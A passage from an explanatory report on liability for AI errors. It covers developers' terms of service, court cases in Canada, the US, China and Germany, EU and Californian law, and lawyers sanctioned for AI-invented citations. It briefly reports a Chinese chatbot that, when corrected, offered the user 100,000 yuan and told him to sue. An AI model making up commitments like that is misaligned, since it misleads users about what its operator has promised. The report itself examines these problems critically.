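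Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar in substance to the old one, but criticises many of its new examples because their answers are obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for accuracy would be a user who wants a yes or no on whether two drugs are safe together when the model is only 60% likely to be right. The user might be left to guess if the model refuses, or might take a hedged answer as permission.

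Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, written principles that guide how its Claude models behave. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules of action. Rules are easier to test, for example by checking whether a model expresses doubt on questions it usually gets wrong. Good character, if training can produce it, might carry over better to situations that no rule anticipated.

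Neither kind of document guarantees accurate answers. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully meet the updated Spec and is exploring new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. A model could also meet a high standard of honesty and still be wrong, for instance by repeating an outdated voting deadline that nothing in its search results contradicted.

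### What the terms of service require of users

The developers train their models to be more reliable, but their contracts leave users to check the outputs. The table covers the terms for individuals in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025). The OpenAI terms apply outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

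| Terms | Checking | Uses they forbid or warn against |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it | Treating output as a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice; using output about a person for decisions that could have a legal or material effect on them |
| Anthropic | Users should not rely on output without independently confirming it | Relying on the service to trade securities, or to give or receive advice about financial products |
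| Microsoft Copilot | Users should check information before they decide or act | Relying on Copilot for important advice |

If everyone followed these terms, authority use would almost disappear. But about half of the messages in OpenAI's study of ChatGPT asked for information or advice. People often ask because they don't know the answer, so they would need a second source to check the reply.

The limits on particular uses are also broader than many users probably realise. On a literal reading, someone who relies on Claude's advice about a mortgage breaks Anthropic's terms, because a mortgage is a financial product. OpenAI bans using output for decisions about people, including credit, employment, housing, insurance and medical decisions. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a ban of this kind is insufficient if the developer promotes the use.

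All three companies exclude warranties, so none of them promises that an answer will be accurate. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is the same, except that it counts only six months of payments. For someone who pays $20 a month, the limits are $240 and $120. These clauses apply only as far as the law allows.

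Contracts with businesses and schools pass the duty to check output on to the customer. OpenAI's business terms make the customer solely responsible for evaluating output, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's terms for schools make the school responsible for deciding whether output suits its purpose, and require it to tell its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them. The duty can therefore fall to a pupil, who knows less about the model's errors than the developer or the school.

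Developers accept some responsibility for what their models write. In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises, with exceptions, to cover businesses that use its API against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. Copyright is the most common subject of such promises, according to Communications of the ACM's *Who is Liable When AI Goes Wrong?*. OpenAI can't inspect every output for copied text or false statements before a customer uses it. Because it covers infringement anyway, its refusal to cover factual errors is partly a commercial choice. A reasonable argument for this choice is that the loss from a false statement depends heavily on what the customer does with it, since a wrong dose is likely to do more harm in a prescription than in a novel.

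### How the same products are advertised

Microsoft introduces Copilot in its terms as "your personal AI companion" and later states that it is "for entertainment purposes only". Users noticed the second phrase in spring 2026. Android Authority's *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026) pointed out that the disclaimer goes well beyond other AI companies' advice to check answers, and that Microsoft was heavily promoting Copilot for business. The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) contrasted the disclaimer with how Microsoft presents Copilot, as an indispensable co-worker.

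That contrast is partly unfair, because Microsoft sells several products under the same name. The $30 version is Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the terms don't apply to it unless a particular app or service states otherwise. But someone who uses "Copilot" at work and at home could easily miss the difference.

According to Briefly's *Microsoft says Copilot isn't just 'for entertainment purposes'*, Microsoft replied that the phrase was "legacy language" from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing, and that it would change the wording in its next update. It told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot is meant for all use cases. Microsoft's (2026) summary of changes to its general Services Agreement from 30 September lists a renamed Copilot section and a clearer account of which versions the agreement covers. The summary doesn't mention the entertainment phrase, which was in the separate Copilot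 terms.

Deleting the phrase about entertainment would make little difference to who bears a loss, because the exclusion of warranties doesn't depend on it, but it would make the warning more believable. People who use Copilot to summarise a contract know they aren't doing it for entertainment, so they may dismiss the whole warning, including the sentence about important advice.

OpenAI's documents contain a milder version of the same tension. The company wants its models to do work people can rely on, but in its terms it tells people not to rely on the output as their only source. These statements are compatible, since the first is a goal and the second determines who bears the loss if OpenAI misses it. A company creates a problem when it encourages people to rely on a product as though the product were already reliable.

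### Whether warnings change what people do

Most users are likely to accept terms of service without reading them, according to Communications of the ACM, so a warning there reaches few people. The Copilot terms containing the phrase about entertainment had been in effect for more than five months before the phrase became news. A notice beside the chat window is easier to see, but users may still not act on it.

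The planted-error experiments with programmers and trained physicians showed that people can know a model may be wrong and still miss its mistakes. But neither experiment compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't, so a warning might still have some effect.

A notice that appears beside every answer doesn't help the reader choose which answers to check. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a user has time to check 10. If the user picks at random, they will find one error on average. If the product marks 20 answers as doubtful, 7 of which are wrong, and the user checks 10 of the marked answers, they will find three or four on average. The benefit depends on how accurate the marking is. This may be why the traffic light based on three other models seemed to help physicians, while the uncertainty displays in the experiment with medical questions did not make people more accurate.

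A general warning can still be true and useful if it gives people information they can act on. "Copilot can make mistakes" is true of a model that is wrong once in 10,000 answers and of one that is wrong once in three. An error rate for the kind of question the user is asking would help them decide whether checking is worth the time. The rate would have to be accurate, since an understated one led the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment to check less.

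Anthropic's terms contain a more specific warning, that output can look accurate because of its "level of detail or specificity" and still be materially wrong. Readers are likely to take an exact date or page number as a sign that someone looked it up, and the warning corrects that mistake. It would do more good beside an answer full of exact dates than in a contract. A deployer could test this by showing the warning there to a random half of its users and comparing how often the two groups open the sources.

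## Liability of the companies that provide the answers

Terms of service bind only the people who accept them, and someone whom a chatbot describes falsely may never have used it. Courts also don't always enforce the terms. Between 2024 and 2026, judges in Canada, the United States, China and Germany each decided whether a company was liable for a false statement its software had written. Users brought two of the cases and third parties brought the other two, and the companies lost one of each.

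### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a chatbot is part of the website

According to Air Canada's chatbot, Jake Moffatt had 90 days after a ticket was issued to apply for the bereavement fare. He paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied six days after booking the first. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but he and the airline could not agree on a refund.

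Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, and it relied on its contract terms without giving a copy to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia. The tribunal took the argument about agents to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site.

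The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. He succeeded on every point. The tribunal awarded him $650.88, the difference between what he paid and the $979.48 he would have paid with the discount, plus interest and fees.

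This is a fault standard, but the tribunal applied it strictly. It heard nothing about how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot, and it found a lack of reasonable care largely because the airline couldn't explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. A deployer with records of its testing and a clear warning beside the answer would have a better defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada defended the case poorly.

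### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe the answer

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case summary, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but after he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary that described an embezzlement case against Mark Walters, a radio host who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

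Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The court first refused to dismiss the case and gave no reasons, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes. In May 2025, after the parties had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the text as a statement of fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things, he had seen several warnings, and the lawsuit came after the model's training data.

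Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and no one contradicted him. Walters argued that it was negligent to release a model known to hallucinate, but the court answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

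Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) considers the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He notes that such lawsuits would be pointless if warnings alone could defeat them. He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry practice, because a company of its size largely sets that practice and will nearly always meet it.

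The warnings mattered in *Walters v OpenAI* because the reader, Riehl, acted on them. Riehl used ChatGPT as a tool, checked the answer and rejected it, so the false statement went no further. The ruling offers much less guidance on a reader who believes such a statement and stops doing business with the person it describes. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) expects the court's assumption about readers to become harder to defend as people trust AI more. She thinks a similar claim would also be hard to win in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement.

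### The Hangzhou ruling: a service, not a product

In June 2025, a man in China asked an AI app about a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he showed it evidence of the mistake, its reply offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that he sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The lawyers Song and Wang date the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates it to January 2026.

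The court held that the offer of payment did not bind the developer. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot make binding promises of its own, and the developer had not authorised it to make any on the company's behalf.

Neither the Hangzhou court nor the Canadian tribunal accepted a chatbot as a legal person, a view that helped the company in Hangzhou but the customer in Canada. Moffatt, the Canadian customer, won because he had relied on a misleading statement and lost money, so his claim didn't depend on whether the chatbot could make a contract. The man in Hangzhou also argued that he had been misled, but he couldn't show that the invented campus had affected any decision he made.

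The court also classed the app's output as a service rather than a product. Under China's product liability rules, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, but because the output was a service, the user had to prove both fault and harm. The court decided against strict liability, reasoning that generating text is not usually a high-risk activity, that developers have limited control over individual answers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation.

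According to Song and Wang, the developer had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and reminding users that answers might be wrong. Liang cites retrieval-augmented generation as one safeguard that has helped Chinese companies defend against liability claims. Chinese law requires providers to remove illegal content, but not to guarantee that everything else is accurate.

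The argument about control is only partly convincing. A developer can't foresee a particular false answer, but it decides how strongly training discourages guessing and whether the app looks things up. Relying on common industry measures also gives a company little legal reason to do more than its competitors, which is the problem Goldman identified. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that courts should also consider how much the content could affect users' rights. A court taking that approach could expect more care from the provider of a medical app than from the provider of a general chatbot.

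### The Munich ruling: Google's own statements

On 20 January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for a Munich publisher's online shop. The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. Google's software had mixed up the publisher with other companies. One of the sources the overview cited was a law firm's warning that didn't mention the publisher.

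The publisher and one of its subsidiaries sent Google a legal letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the email address they had used, so they complained again through its online form. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still gave a similar answer. Two weeks later, Google asked them for more information.

German courts have long limited search engines' responsibility for the pages they link to. A search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. Google argued that the same rule should apply to AI Overviews because they reflect what other websites say. It added that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly.

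The Munich Regional Court rejected these arguments in a judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026). It found that an overview is a new text with its own wording and structure, and that the overview in this case linked the publishers to certain companies although none of the cited pages did. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements because Google introduced the AI and alone controls its algorithms.

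The reasons for protecting search engines did not apply either. People need a search engine to navigate the internet, but they can do without a summary above the results. A search engine can't easily check whether millions of pages are true, whereas Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. The court was also concerned about a gap in protection, as the EU's Court of Justice had been in the SCHUFA case. The publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made.

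The court held that a company is not normally excused for a false statement just because users could disprove it with further research. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German law holds publishers responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim, even if the article inside corrects it. Nothing in the overview indicated that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. Pew's finding that users rarely click an overview's sources supports the court here.

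The court prohibited most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It refused to prohibit a claim that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector, because they had not shown that this was false. It also refused to prohibit a claim that did not appear in the overviews. It did not limit the order to Germany.

The court suggested that Google's duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't have to settle this because the publishers had complained twice. Reports that Google is now liable for every false overview overstate the judgment. The clearest difference from ordinary search is that Google must investigate a complaint about an overview even if the violation isn't obvious.

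The ruling is also preliminary. Google told The Decoder that it was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and Tech Times reported in June that the company would appeal (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026).

Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the wider question in a different case first. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, writes that a higher regional court in Hamm found a similar duty in unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court. He thinks German courts are converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI writes. Courts in Frankfurt and Hamburg had accepted versions of this view in 2025, although the surgeons who sued Google in Frankfurt lost. According to PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, the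 Frankfurt court found that the overview was not false when read in full.

### What explains the different results

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Who complained | What they had to show | Weight of warnings and links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt, Canada | A user | Negligence, reasonable reliance and loss | A link to the correct rule did not excuse the airline | Damages of about $650 |
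| Walters, United States | A third party | A statement readable as fact, and fault | Warnings helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault | Claim rejected |
| Hangzhou, China | A user | Fault and harm | Reminders helped to show reasonable care | Claim rejected |
| Munich, Germany | Two third parties | An unlawful statement attributable to Google | Links and general awareness of AI errors did not excuse Google | Order to stop |

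The remedy sought explains part of the difference. The Munich publishers asked for an order to stop rather than damages, and German law allows such an order without proof of fault. To win damages, they would normally have had to show at least negligence, as Walters had to. A company may also find it much easier to stop repeating one false claim than to pay everyone its model has misdescribed.

The claimants' losses differed too. Moffatt could prove his with receipts. Walters admitted that he had lost nothing, and the man in Hangzhou couldn't show a loss, so both claims would probably have failed even if the companies had given no warnings. None of the four rulings settles whether a company is liable when someone believes a general chatbot despite its warnings and suffers a serious loss.

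Courts have more reason to count a warning against a user than against a third party, because a user who sees the warning can decide to check the answer. The Munich publishers could not protect themselves this way, because their reputation depended on whether strangers checked. A warning helps a third party only if readers act on it, so a court judging how much protection it gave would need evidence of what readers do.

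### American defamation suits after Walters

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The two sides settled, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal conviction. Google did not argue that any of the statements were true.

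In July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google relied on the Georgia decision in *Walters*, but she pointed out that the court there had ruled after seeing evidence about the reader and the warnings. She had no evidence of which warnings Google had shown to whom. Delaware law also does not require a claimant to prove that readers believed the statement.

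Some of Starbuck's allegations rest on the outputs of Google's AI about itself. According to those outputs, it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and its makers had deliberately biased it against people like him. Delaware's test is only whether a claim could possibly succeed, so Adams did not rule out that these outputs were accurate. They seem to be weak evidence, because a model that can generate a false criminal conviction can also generate a false user count, and language models don't normally have access to their developer's usage records or to what its executives intended.

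Starbuck's allegation that he warned Google is stronger. He says he wrote to its legal department twice before the first of the 22 statements. If the people responsible for the product knew what it was writing about him and could have stopped it, that would be evidence of actual malice. Walters had no such evidence. Google can reply that a model writes new text each time, so knowing about one false statement does not mean knowing about the next. But after repeated complaints about its answers on one person, a company could block further answers about that person or check them against sources. Adams did not know exactly what the letters contained, and Starbuck will have to prove that they reached the people responsible for the product.

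PPC Land reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over invented statements that the state's attorney general was suing the company. A case like this could test the law better than Walters did, because a company can point to lost customers and, if a court doesn't consider it a public figure, has to prove only negligence. The court would then have to decide what a reasonably careful provider does to prevent false statements about real companies. Walters offered no evidence on that question.

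### Whether platform immunity covers AI output

American websites are largely immune from liability for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

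On a natural reading of Section 230, an AI company is at least partly responsible for a sentence that its model composed, so it can't use the law's immunity. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The best argument for immunity concerns summaries. If an AI search product accurately summarizes a false accusation from a newspaper's website, it is doing something close to what a search engine does when it shows an extract, because the claim came from someone else and the software only shortened it.

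That argument is much weaker for a hallucination, because no other party provided the false information. The Munich court made a similar distinction when it refused Google the protection that EU law gives to companies that host other people's content. A US court that followed this approach would have to compare each statement with its sources. The company might keep its immunity when it accurately summarized a false page, but lose it when it misrepresented an accurate one.

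Neither Walters nor the July ruling in Starbuck's case decided the point. Google argued in its motion that Starbuck had not adequately alleged damages, publication to other people or actual malice. It assumed for that motion that AI output can be defamatory. Section 230 was not one of its three arguments.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. Unlike the classification in Hangzhou, the directive counts software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

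None of the four claimants could have used the directive. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's or damage to a reputation. The directive is more relevant to someone who takes a wrong dose of a drug because of a chatbot's answer.

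Even that person may not succeed, because the directive's recitals state that information is not a product. The Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

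A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also just bad advice, delivered through software. The injured person could answer that the software wrote the advice and is made to answer questions. A newspaper prints what an author gives it, while a developer can test how often its model recommends dangerous doses and change the model if the results are bad. The directive's text does not clearly settle which argument is right. The claim should be easier when software acts on its own mistake, for example by setting a pump to the wrong dose, because no person has to read the information and decide to follow it.

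Where the directive does apply, disclaimers protect companies much less. A company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts can still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly to blame, so someone who ignored a clear warning could receive less.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect when one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Otherwise, a person harmed by a language model would have to explain why it produced a particular sentence, which even its developer may be unable to do.

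Both the developer of a model and the company that deploys it can be liable. If a company builds a health app on another company's model, it counts as the app's manufacturer, and the model's developer may count as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. The old rules still apply to products already on the market, but a substantially modified product counts as a new one. AI companies replace their models so often that the new rules could soon cover most of the AI products people use.

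### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, mainly to help claimants prove claims that depend on fault. It would not have made AI companies strictly liable. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty caused the AI's harmful output.

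In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. Claims for lost money or a damaged reputation therefore still depend largely on each country's law, and an Italian and a German with the same complaint about the same answer may need to prove different things.

The proposal's withdrawal probably matters most to people whose loss is purely financial. Someone who misses a tax deadline because of a chatbot's answer gets nothing under the Product Liability Directive, and would have to show under national law that the provider was careless and that this carelessness caused the wrong answer. The withdrawn proposal might have made it easier to show the causal link, but the person would still have had to show a breach of duty.

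### California's AB 316

California has taken a narrower approach. Its law AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously.

This would rule out a defence like the one the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada, that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions. A deployer also could not avoid liability by pointing out that no employee chose the words. As companies give AI agents more freedom to act without approval, they might otherwise claim that this freedom reduces their responsibility.

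AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself, so the claimant still needs a legal ground such as negligence or defamation. The defendant can argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was at fault. The law would not have changed the result in Walters, because OpenAI did not need to blame ChatGPT to win.

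## Duties of professionals who sign the work

In most professions, the person who signs a document, such as a legal brief, a consultant's report or a scientific paper, is responsible for its contents, even if a junior colleague or an AI wrote it. The rule gives the duty of checking to someone trained to do it, before anyone else relies on the text. But a signature doesn't prove that the signer checked anything, and lawyers have now signed hundreds of court filings that cite invented cases or misquote real ones.

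### The duty of inquiry

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets this duty for lawyers in American federal courts. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that, as far as they know, existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports their legal claims. A lawyer can be wrong after such an inquiry without breaking the rule, but one who cites a case without opening it has not made that inquiry.

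In June 2023, the court in *Mata v. Avianca* applied the rule to lawyers who had used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss a passenger's injury claim. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, reports that they used it because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

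In his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool, but that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" to ensure their filings are accurate. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had misled the court after the problem came up.

Castel attached one of the invented opinions to his order as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main legal databases, then loaded the opinion's full text, with links to other invented cases, and took several days to remove it. A lawyer who looked the case up during those days might have found it.

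In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which is advisory. It says that managers "must establish clear policies" on their firm's use of generative AI, as quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The opinion also says that how much a lawyer has to verify depends on the tool and the task. That is sensible, but a lawyer could take it to mean that a product sold for legal research needs little checking. In April 2026 a federal appeals court warned against that assumption in the case of the brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, writing that errors remain a risk even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers".

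In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the English High Court dealt with two cases of invented citations together. In Al-Haroun's case, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. Local Government Lawyer reports that lawyers who rely on someone else's research have the same duty to check it as they would if a trainee had done the work.

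According to RPC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risks for Litigation Lawyers*, the judges held that guidance from regulators was not enough by itself to prevent misuse. They also told managing partners of law firms and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures. They decided against contempt proceedings for the two lawyers, but New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) notes that courts in future cases will ask whether those leaders met their responsibilities.

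A senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service cited an invented case in the High Court, a mistake that looking up the case would have prevented. The Guardian, quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), understands that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. If so, a ban on chatbots might not have prevented the mistake, because search engines now show AI answers to people who haven't asked for them.

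### What the check costs and why lawyers skip it

Anyone can check for free whether most American cases exist. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a CourtListener page that looks up one citation at a time, and an interface for software developers that checks all the citations in a brief against more than 18 million on record. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a case usually takes a paid service.

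For a brief with 30 citations, confirming that the cases exist would take half an hour at a minute each. Reading the judgments to see whether they support the brief would take ten hours at 20 minutes each. The lawyers in *Mata* could have discovered the problem by checking that the cases existed, but finding a growing share of errors may require reading the judgments. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstated law.

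Liu and colleagues found that lawyers who skipped the check often blame a lack of time. Others, like Al-Haroun's solicitor, relied on someone else. Knowing about the risk doesn't solve either problem. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students about ChatGPT's weaknesses in summarising academic sources and in complex maths. The warning led students to check the summaries more often but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths. Some trusted ChatGPT with maths anyway, and some said the deadline had left them less time to check.

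Small firms account for most of the known American cases in which lawyers submitted AI-tainted filings. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 of these cases up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, while two firms had more than 1,000. Lawyers in small practices often have no colleague to check citations and may not be able to afford a full database subscription. But small practices are also very common, so the figures don't show that their lawyers are more careless.

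If the lawyer who signs a brief doesn't check it, opposing counsel, court staff and the judge have to. Florida's Supreme Court responded in May 2026 by requiring filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. A lawyer could still sign the statement without opening the cases, but would find it harder to claim afterwards not to have known about the duty.

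### Corrections that made things worse

In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer over briefs full of false citations. After learning that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised not to do it again, then cited more nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence", according to one justice.

Other lawyers have removed the visible fault but kept the argument that depended on it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law that had relied on them. The court called this a cover-up, and the penalties and costs came to about $110,000, the largest total for American lawyers in Charlotin's database as of October 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist, then removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate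 account of the cases. Edits like these make a brief more misleading because a reader can no longer find the error by looking up a false citation or quotation.

The lawyer in Brinsa's example led his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a written policy and training for over 200 staff, the kind of measures that the English judges asked for. The court did not penalize the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. The outcome may be fair to the firm, but the case is also evidence that a policy and training don't guarantee that anyone checks the cited cases.

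Courts now treat a lawyer's conduct after the errors are discovered as a large part of the offence. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a smaller one. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the court ordered two lawyers to pay $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that a lesser penalty might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they moved to correct their brief.

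The outcome also depends on the judge. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from continuing to represent his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. But UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which one judge found "an astonishing number" of wrong and invented citations, and the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful.

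### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A decision can qualify even if the judge only gave a warning. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before any judge wrote about them.

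*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the researcher's database held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. About 60% of them date from 2026, but the quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

That fall will probably shrink as Charlotin finds more decisions. In May he told Scientific American that cases had levelled off at about 350 to 400 a quarter, and his figure for the first quarter has since risen to 462. Between 10 October and 23 November the database grew by 150 cases, more than the 117 it lists for the whole quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Even so, the rapid growth of 2025 has stopped. Fortune (2026) reported that such cases had risen from two or three a month to around five a day in about a year.

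Most of the filers are not lawyers. In October, Vaquill counted 1,492 American entries, of which 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of British entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the other 18% mixed or unclear. The British collection includes suspected and disputed cases.

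Only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000.

### Whether sanctions deter

Some judges have concluded from the growing number of cases that sanctions were too light. Liu and colleagues quote one court's finding that lesser sanctions "have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, and one appeared in four within 30 days. These repeat offenses seem to support the judges' conclusion, although some of the lawyers may have filed the later briefs before a judge had ruled on the first.

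The numbers could also rise without any change in how careful lawyers are, if more people use AI and more judges look for its mistakes. Entries for American lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, but the number of lawyers using AI is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold in a year. A survey that Hicks cites, for example, found that AI use among law students working at firms over the summer rose from 80% to 96% between 2025 and 2026. Lawyers who already used AI may have begun using it for more of their briefs. The database also began in 2025, so Charlotin had to search for the earlier cases afterwards, and by then judges and opposing counsel had learned what to look for.

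*Pro Se Automation* found that people representing themselves filed 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from the usual 11% or so, excluding cases brought by prisoners. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports from the same research that about one complaint in five now contains AI-written text. These filers have no licence to lose, and many don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, so penalties for lawyers are unlikely to deter them.

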